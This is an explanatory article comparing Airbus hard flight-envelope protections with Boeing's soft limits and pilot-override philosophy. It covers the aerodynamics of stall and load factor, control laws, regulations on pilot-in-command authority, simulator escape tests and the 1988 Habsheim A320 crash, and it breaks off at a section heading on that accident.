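# Who has the final say in the cockpit: Airbus limits, Boeing pilot authority and the accidents that tested them

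## Flight limits and what final authority means

Most new airliners use fly-by-wire, in which computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. Designers have to decide how those computers should respond when a pilot makes a dangerous input. Airbus programs its fly-by-wire airliners to stay within set limits however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing has traditionally built aircraft that warn the pilot and resist the input, but let the pilot override that resistance.

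Pilots and engineers have argued over that choice since the late 1980s, and both sides can cite accidents in their favour. Pilots have stalled airliners that had nothing seriously wrong with them, and computers acting on false sensor readings have pushed airliners towards the ground while their crews tried to pull up. Judging such cases requires a little aerodynamics and a more precise definition of "final authority" than the usual one.

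### Angle of attack and stall

A wing makes lift by meeting the oncoming air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack. It is easy to confuse with pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. An aircraft with its nose level can still have a very high angle of attack if it is sinking so fast that the air meets the wing from below.

The standard equation for lift is

L = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C_L

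where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that rises with the angle of attack. Because speed enters as a square, an aircraft at 200 knots has four times the lift it would have at 100 knots and the same angle. An aircraft that slows down in level flight therefore has to raise its angle of attack to keep lift equal to weight. The FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a chapter of the pilot handbook of the US Federal Aviation Administration, illustrates this with an aircraft that needs 3 degrees at high speed, 6 in the cruise and 12 when slow.

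A wing stalls when its angle of attack exceeds a critical value, which the FAA puts at roughly 16 to 20 degrees depending on the design. The airflow then separates from the top of the wing and lift falls. The wing still produces some lift, but too little to hold the aircraft up. A stall can happen at any speed and any pitch attitude. The FAA gives the example of a pilot who pulls back sharply in a dive. The aircraft briefly continues along its old path while the wing rotates, so the angle of attack quickly reaches the critical value at a speed well above the aircraft's normal stall speed.

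To recover from a stall, the pilot has to reduce the angle of attack, which usually means lowering the nose and losing height. Close to the ground, pilots instinctively want to do the opposite. Without a dedicated indicator, they also cannot see the angle of attack, and the FAA warns that airspeed alone is an unreliable guide to it. Flight control computers typically read the angle from small vanes on the outside of the fuselage, so their response to a stall is only as reliable as the vane readings.

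### Load factor, bank and speed

Load factor is lift divided by weight, in units of g. In steady level flight it is 1 g. A turn raises it, and the amount follows from one line of trigonometry. When the aircraft banks, its lift tilts with the wings, and only the vertical part, L × cos(bank), holds the aircraft up. To keep its height the aircraft needs that part to equal its weight W:

L × cos(bank) = W, so the load factor L/W = 1/cos(bank)

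At 60 degrees of bank, the cosine is 0.5, so the load factor is 2 g. The wings carry twice the aircraft's weight, and everyone on board feels twice as heavy. At 80 degrees, the load factor is 5.76 g.

Turning also raises the stalling speed, which increases with the square root of the load factor. An airliner that stalls at 150 knots in straight and level flight would stall at about 212 knots in a level turn with a 60-degree bank. A pilot who turns steeply at low speed can therefore stall at an airspeed that would have been safe before the turn.

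The aircraft's structure sets another boundary. Engineers design it to bear a limit load factor, the highest they expect in normal operation, without damage. It must also bear one and a half times that load without failing, though parts may bend. For a large airliner, the limit is usually 2.5 g, so the structure must withstand 3.75 g without failing. Much of the argument about load limits concerns the range between these two figures, where a pilot may damage the aircraft and still land it.

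Bank and pitch have no such sharp physical limit. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* counts an aircraft as upset when it unintentionally exceeds 45 degrees of bank, 25 degrees nose up or 10 degrees nose down. Airbus sets wider limits. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Airbus A350, which add requirements for a feature that the ordinary certification rules do not cover, describe a system that stops the aircraft at 67 degrees of bank, 30 degrees nose up and 15 degrees nose down. The 67-degree limit is consistent with the calculation above, since a level turn at that angle takes about 2.56 g, roughly the most the structure is meant to bear.

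Flying too fast is also dangerous, because it overloads the structure and, near the speed of sound, can disturb the airflow that the controls depend on. Manufacturers set a maximum operating speed and a higher design dive speed, which the aircraft should never reach in service. When the FAA proposed rules for the system that limits the A350's speed, it said that if the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the speed settles 10 knots below the design dive speed, or the equivalent margin in Mach number. If the pilot lets go, the speed drops back below the operating maximum. Even a strict limit may therefore let the pilot exceed the maximum operating speed.

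### Autopilot and control law

Strictly speaking, an autopilot is a system that moves the controls to hold an altitude, heading or programmed route the pilots have selected, though people often use the word for all the automation in a cockpit. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) groups the autopilot with automatic thrust control and with the flight director, which shows the pilots on their displays where to steer.

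Regulators require that pilots be able to disconnect an autopilot quickly. The FAA's *Flight guidance system* (2022), the American design rule for this equipment, requires manufacturers to give each pilot a quick disengagement control on the control wheel or its equivalent, and to put the one for automatic thrust on the thrust levers. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the system failed to disengage. *SE032*, an industry safety measure listed on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, goes further and asks designers to make autopilots give way when a pilot applies significant force to the manual controls.

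A control law is the set of rules by which the computers turn the pilot's inputs into surface movements. It applies when the pilot is flying by hand with the autopilot off. In an aircraft with mechanical linkages, pulling further on the column moves the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, by a corresponding amount. In an Airbus with everything working, a pilot who pulls on the sidestick is in effect requesting a certain load factor, and the computers work out how much elevator will produce it.

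Envelope protection on a fly-by-wire aircraft belongs to this layer. The flight envelope is the range of speed, angle of attack, load and attitude within which an aircraft can fly safely, and envelope protection is any automatic function that keeps the aircraft inside it. Another notice on the A350, the FAA's *Special Conditions*, lists angle of attack, load factor, bank, pitch and speed as the protected quantities and explains that the control laws change as the aircraft approaches or passes a limit.

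Pressing the disconnect button turns off the autopilot but leaves the control law active. The American rule on disengagement requires a quick way to turn off the autopilot and automatic thrust, but not the control law. Airbus crews can force the aircraft into a law with fewer protections by switching off some of its computers, but they have no quick disconnect button for this.

### What the law gives the pilot in command

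On paper, the pilot in command has the final say. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international standards for flying, gives that pilot "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command" in its *Rules of the Air* (2024). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats the sentence word for word. In American law, section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules, published online in the eCFR as *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot directly responsible for, and "the final authority" on, the operation of the aircraft.

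These rules establish who answers for a flight, so they don't settle the design question in Boeing's favour. ICAO makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", which would be odd wording in a rule about how controls should work. The texts are concerned with the captain's authority in relation to other people. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) give the captain full control "without limitation, over other crewmembers and their duties", and that sentence doesn't mention computers.

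Section 91.3 also lets the pilot break rules in an emergency, but only "any rule of this part", meaning the part on how people operate aircraft. The standards for how manufacturers build airliners are in a different part. An emergency can therefore excuse a captain from a speed restriction, but it doesn't change what the elevator does when the captain pulls back on the controls. In *The Pilot in Command and the FARs*, a law review article, Speciale and VenHuizen find that the American rules clearly make the pilot in command the final authority but often don't specify what follows from that, including which pilot is in command when two share a cockpit. Such rules were never likely to settle whether a pilot or a control law has the final say.

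The best evidence is how the FAA, whose own rules make the pilot the final authority, has treated hard limits. It described the A350's system as one that keeps the pilot from "inadvertently or intentionally" exceeding the limit load factor. It acknowledged that pilots can manoeuvre conventional aircraft past that load, and that some have come to rely on doing so to avoid collisions or recover from upsets, but wrote that it had "no regulatory or safety reason to inhibit the design concept". The agency's proposal, published in December 2013, received no comments.

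The FAA did require the computers to allow the pilot at least 2 g with the flaps and slats extended and at least 2.5 g with them retracted, easing to 2.25 g above the maximum operating speed. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, had proposed the same 2.5 g minimum for the A350 in 2009, and neither regulator required that pilots be able to override the limit.

It is fair to object that a captain is responsible for a flight even though an engineer decided years earlier what the captain can do in an emergency. This is a serious argument for changing the law or the aircraft, but it does not show that present law forbids hard limits.

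### Three questions about authority

To compare the two designs, final authority has to be defined in engineering terms, as the power to decide what the aircraft does when the pilot and the automation disagree. Even this definition combines three separate questions.

In ordinary airline flying, the pilots, not envelope protection, decide whether to climb, divert or land. Even when an Airbus pilot reaches a limit in a steep turn, the decision to turn was the pilot's.

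The people who wrote the control law, together with the regulators who approved it, set the hard limits on a pilot's commands. When the computer enforces one of these limits against the pilot, it is carrying out a decision the design team made in advance. The team had time, test data and no fear when it made that decision, but it could not see the situation the pilot would face.

Regulations require that pilots be able to disconnect an autopilot instantly. Whether they can switch off a control law depends on the manufacturer and on what has failed. An off switch is also little use to a crew who do not know which system is moving the controls, or who have only seconds to find out.

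The answers can differ within the same flight. When the autopilot is engaged, the pilots have chosen the goal and can take over at any time. When they fly an Airbus by hand, they choose the goal and make every input, but they do not set the flight limits and cannot quickly remove them. Whether they have "final authority" therefore depends on which question is meant, and much of the disagreement between the Airbus and Boeing schools comes from answering different questions.

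### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit is one the pilot cannot exceed with the normal controls while the protection is working, though failures can disable it. With a soft limit, the system warns the pilot and resists, but the pilot can exceed the limit by pushing or pulling harder. Airways, an aviation magazine, describes Boeing's version as "soft stops" that the pilot feels through the controls, backed by visual and spoken alerts. The industry has not settled on one type. For new aircraft, SKYbrary's *SE040* calls for protection against low speed, excessive bank and uneven thrust "using hard or soft limits".

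Defenders of hard limits argue that a pilot who knows the computers will keep the aircraft within its limits can pull all the way back on the controls immediately, and so get the most out of the aircraft without stalling or breaking it. Defenders of soft limits argue that no designer can foresee every emergency, so the pilot must be able to exceed the limits when saving the aircraft requires that risk.

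Both claims have credible support. The FAA accepted in its A350 conditions that pilots used to load limiting may feel freer to use full stick, because they know the system will protect the structure. On the other side, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999) quotes Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot and an official of the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union. Rogers granted that more than 3.8 g might damage an aircraft, but said its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

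That is a good argument for load factor, but it applies only when the airliner is flying fast enough. An airliner that stalls at 150 knots in level flight cannot reach 2.5 g below about 237 knots, because its wing stalls first. EASA's 2.5 g minimum likewise applies only where the wing can supply the lift. Below that speed, permission to exceed 2.5 g is useless, and the limit on angle of attack is the one that matters. Overriding that limit could gain the pilot at most the small margin between the maximum angle the computers allow and the stall, and pulling past the stall reduces lift. The case for letting pilots exceed a limit is therefore much stronger for load factor than for angle of attack, as long as the computers have the correct angle.

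## The Airbus and Boeing designs compared

Airbus introduced its hard limits on the A320, a single-aisle airliner that entered service in 1988, and has kept the same basic scheme on its later fly-by-wire airliners. Bernard Ziegler, a former fighter pilot who became Airbus's chief test pilot and later its head of engineering, did the most to shape the design. He argued that a pilot in trouble should be able to make the largest possible control input without stalling or breaking the aircraft.

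The A320 divided opinion from the start. It had a two-pilot cockpit while the industry was still arguing over removing the flight engineer, and it put far more software between the pilots and the control surfaces than earlier airliners had. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, recalls that many experts thought the aircraft easier to fly, while others called its automation dangerous. In his view, people did not realise at first how far the pilot's job had shifted from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that controlled it.

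Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service seven years later. Boeing wanted it to feel as much as possible like its older aircraft, and many of the differences between the two designs follow from that decision.

### What the Airbus sidestick commands

An Airbus pilot flies by hand with a sidestick, a short spring-loaded handle beside the seat. Pulling it commands something close to a load factor. More exactly, the computers blend load factor with pitch rate, which is how fast the nose rises or falls. Engineers call the blend C* (pronounced "C-star"). Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center and the FAA, give its original form as

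C* = Δn + (V_c / g) × q

where Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q the pitch rate in radians per second, g the acceleration due to gravity and V_c a fixed "crossover" speed of about 240 knots.

In a steady pull-up at speed V and pitch rate q, the load factor increases by V × q / g. At 240 knots, a pitch rate of 1 degree per second adds about 0.22 g, and the two terms of C* are equal. At 120 knots, the same pitch rate adds only 0.11 g, while the pitch-rate term stays at 0.22. The stick therefore mostly commands pitch rate at low speed and load factor at high speed. Airbus varies the weighting with airspeed, but the principle is the same.

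When an Airbus pilot lets go of the stick, the command returns to zero and the computers move the elevator to keep the aircraft on roughly the same flight path. They also adjust the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that carries the elevator, so that the elevator can return to its neutral position. This adjustment is called trimming, and pilots of older aircraft do it themselves.

The drawback of this convenience is that the Airbus law removes speed stability. When a conventional aircraft slows below the speed the pilot has trimmed for, its nose drops and it regains speed. In an Airbus, if the pilot reduces thrust and leaves the stick alone, the computers keep raising the nose to hold the path while the speed falls. In practice, crews use automatic thrust to hold the speed.

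Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that the Airbus control law does not meet American certification rules, which require speed stability. To show an equivalent level of safety, Airbus had to use the protections to restore that stability at the edges of the flight envelope. The A320 therefore needed some form of envelope protection, regardless of its designers' views on pilot authority. The certification requirement doesn't explain why Airbus made the limits hard, however, since a system that merely pushed back against the pilot at low speed would also make an aircraft speed-stable.

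### The limits in normal law

Airbus calls the control law that applies when everything is working "normal law". Rogers's report for the American pilots' union, *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), gives the A320's maximum load factor as 2.5 g. The other figures below come from the A330 and A350, which follow the A320's scheme.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g with flaps and slats retracted; 0 g to +2 g with slats extended |
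| Pitch | 30 degrees nose up, reducing to 25 at low speed; 15 degrees nose down |
| Bank | 67 degrees; 45 degrees above the maximum operating speed |
| Speed | Above the maximum operating speed, the computers raise the nose and reduce the effect of forward stick |
| Angle of attack | A maximum slightly below the angle that gives the most lift |

Moving the stick sideways in an Airbus commands a roll rate. When the pilot centres the stick, the aircraft holds its bank angle, provided that angle is no more than 33 degrees. The FAA's conditions for the A350 describe "positive spiral stability" beyond that point, meaning that the aircraft rolls back towards 33 degrees unless the pilot keeps the stick over. This makes 33 degrees something like a soft limit, while the hard limit is 67 degrees.

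The A350's speed protection complicated its certification. Engineers normally calculate an airliner's design dive speed from a standard dive set out in the rules. The FAA noted that the A350 could not fly that dive, because its computers limit how far the pilot can push the nose down at high speed. The agency had to specify a different set of manoeuvres for the calculation.

### Angle-of-attack protection and alpha floor

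Engineers write angle of attack as the Greek letter alpha, and Airbus names two values after it. The protection begins at the lower one, alpha-prot, and the pilot can command no more than the higher one, alpha-max.

As the aircraft reaches alpha-prot, the computers stop treating the stick as a request for load factor and pitch rate. Stick position now sets the angle of attack directly:

α = α_prot + s × (α_max − α_prot)

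where s is 0 with the stick centred and 1 with it fully back. If alpha-prot were 11 degrees and alpha-max 15, a pilot holding the stick halfway back would get 13 degrees. A pilot who let go would get 11, and one who pulled as hard as possible would get 15 and no more. Alpha-max is generally below the angle of greatest lift, so the pilot gives up a little lift in exchange for protection from the stall. Rogers objects that this last bit of performance might be what an aircraft needs to clear the ground.

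Limiting the angle of attack does not stop an aircraft from descending. A wing at a high angle makes a lot of drag, and without enough thrust the aircraft will sink even though it has not stalled. Airbus therefore added an automatic thrust function called alpha floor. At a high angle of attack, it sets the engines to the full thrust that pilots use for take-off or for abandoning a landing, wherever the thrust levers are and even if the pilots have switched automatic thrust off. The engines stay at that setting until the crew disconnect the function.

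American regulators have never added these features to their ordinary rules. The FAA's conditions for the A380 cover high-angle protection and alpha floor together, and set separate requirements for load factor, speed, pitch and roll. Decades after the A320 entered service, the FAA still described the high-angle protection on the A321neo XLR, a long-range member of the same family, as "novel or unusual".

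### Alternate and direct law

Normal law depends on good data and working computers. According to Airbus, normal law's protections survive any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. The aircraft then changes to alternate law or direct law.

Alternate law keeps the automatic trim and the limit on load factor. The other protections depend on the failure. The A330 has two versions of alternate law: one keeps the bank limit, and the other drops both the bank and pitch limits. The hard limit on angle of attack can be replaced by a function called low-speed stability, which lowers the nose as the aircraft slows but lets the pilot override it by pulling back. This function is also lost if the computers no longer have reliable airspeed data. An Airbus in alternate law can therefore stall.

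In direct law, the stick position sets the elevator position, much as in an older aircraft. No protections remain, and the automatic trim stops, so a message appears on the pilots' displays instructing them to trim by hand. On an A320 in alternate law, lowering the landing gear puts pitch control into direct law. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists one further level, a mechanical backup, in which the pilots control pitch with the trim system and steer with the rudder pedals.

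A crew can also make these changes deliberately. Switching off two of the three units that supply air data, such as speed and angle of attack, puts the aircraft into alternate law. On the A330, switching off all three primary flight control computers produces direct law. The switches are on the overhead panel, and the crew have to know which combination to use.

Airbus has been trying to narrow the gap between normal and alternate law. It acknowledges that pilots must keep the aircraft's limits in mind in alternate law. It reports adding more alerts and protections to that law since 2020, along with autopilots that can stay engaged through some sensor failures. Since 2021 its aircraft have had a backup that estimates airspeed from angle of attack, weight and load factor. These changes suggest that Airbus sees the sudden loss of protection as a weakness in the original design.

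### How the 777 and 787 respond

Underneath, Boeing's fly-by-wire is surprisingly similar. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe the pitch law of the 777 and 787 as C* with an extra term for airspeed:

C*U = C* − K × (V − V_ref)

V_ref is the speed the pilot has trimmed for, and K sets how strongly the aircraft returns to it. If a 777 pilot trims for 250 knots and then reduces thrust, the extra term makes the computers lower the nose as the speed drops, and the aircraft descends and returns to about 250 knots. An A320 flown the same way, with automatic thrust off, would hold its path and keep slowing until the angle-of-attack protection took effect.

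Niedermeier and Lambregts review simulator studies of the two behaviours and do not find either clearly better. One study found that pilots controlled airspeed less well without speed stability. Another found that removing it reduced their workload on approach, and that most pilots came to like flying without it. Some of those pilots, though, expected trouble if a failure meant they had to trim the aircraft themselves again.

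Because the 777 is speed-stable throughout, Boeing could add its protections to an aircraft that feels conventional to fly. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a Boeing engineer's account of the system, uses envelope "protection" for soft limits like the 777's and envelope "limiting" for hard ones.

A 777 pilot cannot trim the aircraft for a speed below a set minimum, so flying any slower means holding a steady pull on the control column. Closer to the stall, the force rises more steeply, the automatic stabilizer trim stops, and a device called a stick shaker vibrates the column. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft. The pilot also cannot trim beyond the maximum operating speed, and has to hold a continuous push to go faster.

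In Boeing's design, a motor turns the control wheel back against the pilot when the bank exceeds about 35 degrees. The pilot can overcome the motor by turning the wheel harder, and full wheel still commands full roll.

The 777 gives pilots less help with load factor than with other limits. Rogers finds that the pilot's only cue that the aircraft has reached 2.5 g is the rising force on the column, and suggests that Boeing add a warning.

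The 777's counterpart to alpha floor is the autothrottle "wake-up", which engages an armed but inactive autothrottle and adds thrust if the speed falls too low. It is a weaker safeguard because the pilots must have armed the autothrottle and because it does not work in every mode.

Boeing's system also degrades in steps. In normal mode, three primary flight computers calculate commands for the control surfaces and send them to four simpler electronic units that drive the actuators. If the computers lose too much data, such as all airspeed information, the system drops to secondary mode, which has no envelope protection. In direct mode, the electronic units move the surfaces according to the position of the pilots' controls, without input from the flight computers. Two wing spoiler panels and a backup stabilizer control work mechanically in all three modes.

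Pilots can select direct mode themselves with one guarded switch on the overhead panel, which disconnects the flight computers. Rogers pointed out that Airbus offers no comparable way to reach direct law "readily". The difference matters most when a sensor has failed and the computers have not detected the fault, because the crew may then be trying to override a system that is working as designed.

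### Linked columns and independent sidesticks

On a 777, a mechanical linkage joins the captain's column and wheel to the first officer's, so when one pilot pulls, both columns move. Motors also move the controls while the autopilot is flying, and the throttle levers move when the autothrottle changes the thrust. Each pilot can therefore see and feel what the other pilot, or the autopilot, is commanding.

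Airbus sidesticks have no such linkage. Neither stick moves when the other does, and both stay still while the autopilot flies. The thrust levers also stay where the pilots put them while the automatic thrust changes engine power. If both pilots move their sticks at once, the computers add the two commands, up to the maximum that one stick could command. Either pilot can take sole control by pressing a button on the stick.

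Bartley writes that Boeing's linkage prevents conflicting inputs from the two pilots. That is true of the signal that reaches the computers, but the pilots can still push against each other, and the linkage's more useful effect is that both will notice if they do. Boeing argued in a statement at the 2000 Farnborough Air Show that people handle complicated tasks better when they can see and feel what is happening, especially under stress. It cited no particular study, but the point is plausible, since an Airbus pilot has to look at the instruments or ask to learn what a colleague is doing with the stick.

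The choice of stick may also have influenced the choice of limits. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, an American research company, which suggested that rising forces do not work well as a warning on a control that moves only a short distance. He concluded that Airbus may have had no alternative to hard limits once it had chosen a sidestick. The research deserves caution because it is unpublished and comes partly from a competitor. Airbus's alternate law also counts against his conclusion, because its low-speed stability is a soft limit on a sidestick. It lowers the nose, so the pilot has to hold the stick further back, and it does not rely on extra force in the pilot's hand.

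### Holding full roll past 70 degrees

The difference between the two designs is clearest when a pilot flying by hand at moderate speed moves the control fully to the right and holds it there.

If the pilot of an A320 holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft rolls at the rate the stick commands until it reaches 67 degrees of bank, where the roll stops. Past 33 degrees, it would start to roll back if the pilot let go. Maintaining height at 67 degrees would take slightly more than the 2.5 g the computers allow, so even if the pilot also pulls the stick fully back, the vertical part of the lift is about 98% of the weight and the aircraft begins a slow descent.

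In a 777, the roll starts in much the same way. At about 35 degrees the wheel begins to resist the pilot, and the other pilot's wheel moves too. If the pilot overcomes the force, the aircraft keeps rolling through 67 degrees and then 70. A level turn at 70 degrees takes 2.92 g, which is above the limit load factor, although the structure should withstand it without failing. An airliner that stalls at 150 knots in straight and level flight would stall at about 256 knots in that turn. The aircraft will lose height quickly if the pilot does not pull that hard, and it will roll upside down if the pilot keeps the wheel turned.

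Airline pilots have almost no reason to bank past 67 degrees, so the Airbus bank limit mostly protects against mistakes by a confused or disoriented pilot and barely restricts a competent one. On the 777, the pilot, or the colleague watching the other control wheel, has to recognise the mistake.

Boeing's roll control in normal flight has since become more like Airbus's. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe the 777's roll control as basically direct, so the pilot has to level the wings after a gust, as in an older aircraft. The 787 has a control law much like Airbus's, in which the wheel commands a roll rate and the computers hold the bank angle. Pilots need to make gentler inputs with such laws. In a 2010 experiment by the German Aerospace Center, pilots in an A330 simulator flew into the turbulent wake of another aircraft. Many made the disturbance worse with large, abrupt stick movements,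 because the computers were already correcting it.

### What each maker says about authority

Airbus says envelope protection is meant to allow "the best aircraft performance and control authority" while reducing the risk of overstressing or losing control of the aircraft. It also credits such protection with a steep fall in loss-of-control accidents. Airbus compares the system to anti-lock brakes, because a pilot can pull the stick all the way back without stalling, just as a driver can stamp on the pedal without locking the wheels. Ziegler's supporters stressed this advantage, particularly for a crew who suddenly hear a warning that they are about to hit a mountain.

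Boeing stated its position most bluntly in the 2000 statement: "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". Frank Santoni, the 777's chief pilot, told the Farnborough audience that Boeing engineered its cockpits to "put the full capabilities of the airplane under the pilot's command". Boeing also claimed in the statement that training a pilot for the 777 cost 18 to 32% less than for competing types, and took 22 days instead of 26 to 29. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing developed the 777's cockpit from its earlier designs partly to reduce conversion training. Familiar controls may well be safer for pilots who have spent their careers with them, but Boeing also had a commercial reason to promote them.

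An earlier Boeing presentation took a more balanced view of automation. In *Boeing flight deck design philosophy*, a set of slides for a NASA conference, Stoll (1990) assigned the crew guidance, control, navigation, keeping clear of other aircraft and operating the aircraft's systems. Stoll counted safety and fewer errors among automation's benefits, but the problems he listed included crews who relied on it too much and designers who never conveyed their intentions to pilots.

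Airbus also says that the pilot has final authority. *Main differences between Airbus and Boeing* (alf5071h, 2004), a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, lists ten principles behind Airbus cockpits. The first gives the pilot "final authority with adequate information and means to exercise this authority". Under the second, pilots should obtain full authority through "simple intuitive actions", in a design that aims to remove the risk of overstressing the aircraft. The post is second-hand evidence, but the principles match how Airbus describes its protections elsewhere. For Airbus, authority means quickly getting everything the aircraft can safely give, while Boeing's version includes the right to decide that an emergency justifies going beyond that.

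Boeing's aircraft restrict and override pilots more than the slogan implies. Pilots cannot trim the 777 below a minimum speed, although they can fly slower by pulling back on the controls. When the thrust of its two engines differs by more than about 10%, the computers apply rudder automatically. Rogers complained that airlines could buy the 777 with its engines set below the thrust they could produce, and that the crew could not obtain the rest even in an emergency. He contrasted it with the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, whose pilots could push the throttles through a physical stop to get extra thrust. On the 737 MAX, Boeing installed MCAS, which could push the nose down while the pilots were pulling up.

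### The same escape manoeuvre in both aircraft

In the late 1990s, the pilots' union tested the competing claims by having its pilots fly simulated escapes from rising ground in an Airbus A330-200 in Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 in Seattle. On conventional airliners, pilots raise the nose at about 3 degrees per second to between 15 and 20 degrees, then hold it at the point where the stick shaker starts. Raising the nose slowly keeps them from stalling or overstressing the aircraft, but it takes time, and following the stick shaker precisely is difficult.

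Airbus recommended a much simpler technique, applying full thrust and pulling the stick all the way back. The A330 performed better and more consistently this way than with the 3-degree pull, and the pilots needed no special training. The pilots also reached their targets more quickly and consistently in the A330 than in the 777. When the testers compared the aircraft using set inputs, without the pilots' moment-to-moment corrections, they found no distinct advantage for the 777's soft limits. The 777 could pitch up faster and pull more g, but it did not necessarily lose less height.

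These results are more convincing because they supported Airbus on the point it cared about most, even though the union was arguing for more pilot authority. Rogers also found that none of the American airlines flying fly-by-wire Airbuses had adopted the full-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent, so their pilots were not using the protection as Ziegler had intended. Boeing's advice also proved cautious, since a sharp pull to 17.5 degrees generally worked better in the 777 than the 3-degree-per-second method.

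The test pilots still preferred soft limits. Rogers called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of an emergency the designers had not foreseen. He gave an example from an older Airbus, the A300. Its designers had assumed that the aircraft would never exceed a certain rate of roll, even in an emergency, and programmed a monitor to reset the cockpit displays if it did. An A300 exceeded that rate during an upset, and the crew temporarily lost all their displays. The FAA has acknowledged a milder concern, that envelope protection can restrict manoeuvring and make an aircraft behave in unfamiliar ways.

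Rogers also argued that a fixed 2.5 g limit is too strict for a lightly loaded aircraft. An A320 at its take-off weight of 169,750 pounds must withstand one and a half times 2.5 g, a total load of about 636,600 pounds. Near the end of a flight, at 130,000 pounds, the aircraft would reach the same total load at 4.9 g. But an Airbus engineering executive told Rogers that no analysis supported that figure, and the rules require the structure to withstand only about 3.8 g at any fuel load. A wing that can bear the total load may still have parts that fail at the higher acceleration.

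His committee recommended combining the two designs. The aircraft would have hard limits, so that a pilot could immediately pull the controls all the way back, and a button that removed those limits in an emergency. A pilot diving towards the ground could then choose to risk overstressing the aircraft.

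## Airbus protection close to the ground: Habsheim, Bilbao and the Hudson

When the American pilots' union simulated escapes from rising ground, the pilots who pulled the Airbus sidestick all the way back also had full thrust. But three A320 crews have pulled back hard within about 100 feet of the surface with their engines idling or failed, and all three aircraft still came down, one into trees at Habsheim in France, one onto a runway at Bilbao in Spain and one into the Hudson River in New York.

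None of the three aircraft reached alpha-max, the highest angle of attack the computers allow.

| Flight | Angle of attack near the end | Alpha-max | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 296, Habsheim, 1988 | about 15° | 17.5° | about 2.5° |
| Iberia 1456, Bilbao, 2001 | about 10° | 15° | about 5° |
| US Airways 1549, Hudson River, 2009 | 13–14° | 17.5° | about 3.5° |

Alpha-max was lower at Bilbao because the crew had extended the flaps fully. At Habsheim, the aircraft did not have time to increase its angle of attack to alpha-max. At Bilbao and on the Hudson, the protection held the angle down.

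### Air France 296 at Habsheim

On 26 June 1988, an A320 that Air France had received two days earlier flew low over an air show at Habsheim, a small airfield near Mulhouse, with 130 passengers on board. It sank into the forest beyond the runway, and three passengers died in the fire that followed.

The captain, Michel Asseline, ran Air France's A320 training. The BEA's *Final Report* (1989), written by a French government commission, transcribes his briefing to his first officer, Pierre Mazières, as they taxied out. They would fly the aircraft across the airfield at 100 feet with the wheels down, slowing until it reached the highest angle of attack the computers permitted. Mazières would adjust the thrust to keep the aircraft level and, at Asseline's signal, select full thrust for the climb away. Asseline would switch off alpha floor, the function that automatically applies full thrust at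 a high angle of attack, because it would interrupt the demonstration. He said he had done the manoeuvre twenty times. The BEA thought the number was probably right but doubted that he had done it so close to the ground.

The crew found the airfield late and started down only 5.5 nautical miles from it, which was too close to lose height and speed and then settle into steady level flight. Asseline set the engines to idle for the descent and left them there. The aircraft was still descending at about 600 feet per minute when it passed 100 feet, and it levelled off at about 30 feet. The trees, about 40 feet high, began 60 metres beyond the end of the grass runway.

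| Seconds before impact (approximate) | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 ft | 151 kt | Descending with engines idling |
| 17 | 50 ft | 141 kt | Still descending |
| 7 | 32 ft | 123 kt | Roughly level |
| 4–5 | about 30 ft | 122 kt | Asseline selects full thrust; angle-of-attack protection begins |
| 1 | about 30 ft | 112 kt | Stick fully back; engine fans at 67% speed |
| 0 | about 30 ft | 114 kt | Engine fans at 83–84% speed |

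The BEA could not establish why Asseline went below 100 feet. He was used to runways two or three kilometres long with control towers about 100 feet high. Habsheim had a short grass strip and a 40-foot tower, which may have made him think he was higher than he was. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, called out the heights over the cockpit loudspeaker but not through the pilots' headsets. Mazières stopped talking at two of the calls, so he, at least, seems to have heard them.

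### Whether the thrust came late

Immediately after the accident, the pilots said they had selected full thrust and had not received it. The commission compared the flight data recorder, the engine noise on the cockpit voice recorder and the soundtrack of a spectator's video. All three show the engines speeding up as soon as Asseline moved the levers.

The spectator's video is particularly valuable because the engines can be heard accelerating on it, which is evidence independent of the flight data recorder, and the recorder was at first misread. Technicians misread eight seconds of data from the last part of the flight, probably because of a fold in the tape or dust on it, and their software reversed the signs of some control positions. The investigators cleaned the tape, read it again and checked the final part bit by bit.

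The pilots' impression that the engines were not responding is understandable, though, because a jet engine accelerates slowly from idle. At Habsheim, the fans took four seconds to go from 29% to 67% of full speed, and only one more to reach 83%. Certification rules required enough thrust for a 3.2% climb eight seconds after the pilot asked for it, but the aircraft hit the trees after about five. When members of the commission flew the manoeuvre, they had the same impression.

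Asseline's plan to switch off alpha floor, which attracts suspicion, probably made no difference. The function does not work below 100 feet, and even if it had been working, it would have acted only at an angle of attack of 15 degrees. The recorder shows 13 degrees at about the moment Asseline pushed the levers forward and 14 to 15 degrees from the next second, so alpha floor would have applied thrust no sooner than he did.

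### Whether more nose-up would have cleared the trees

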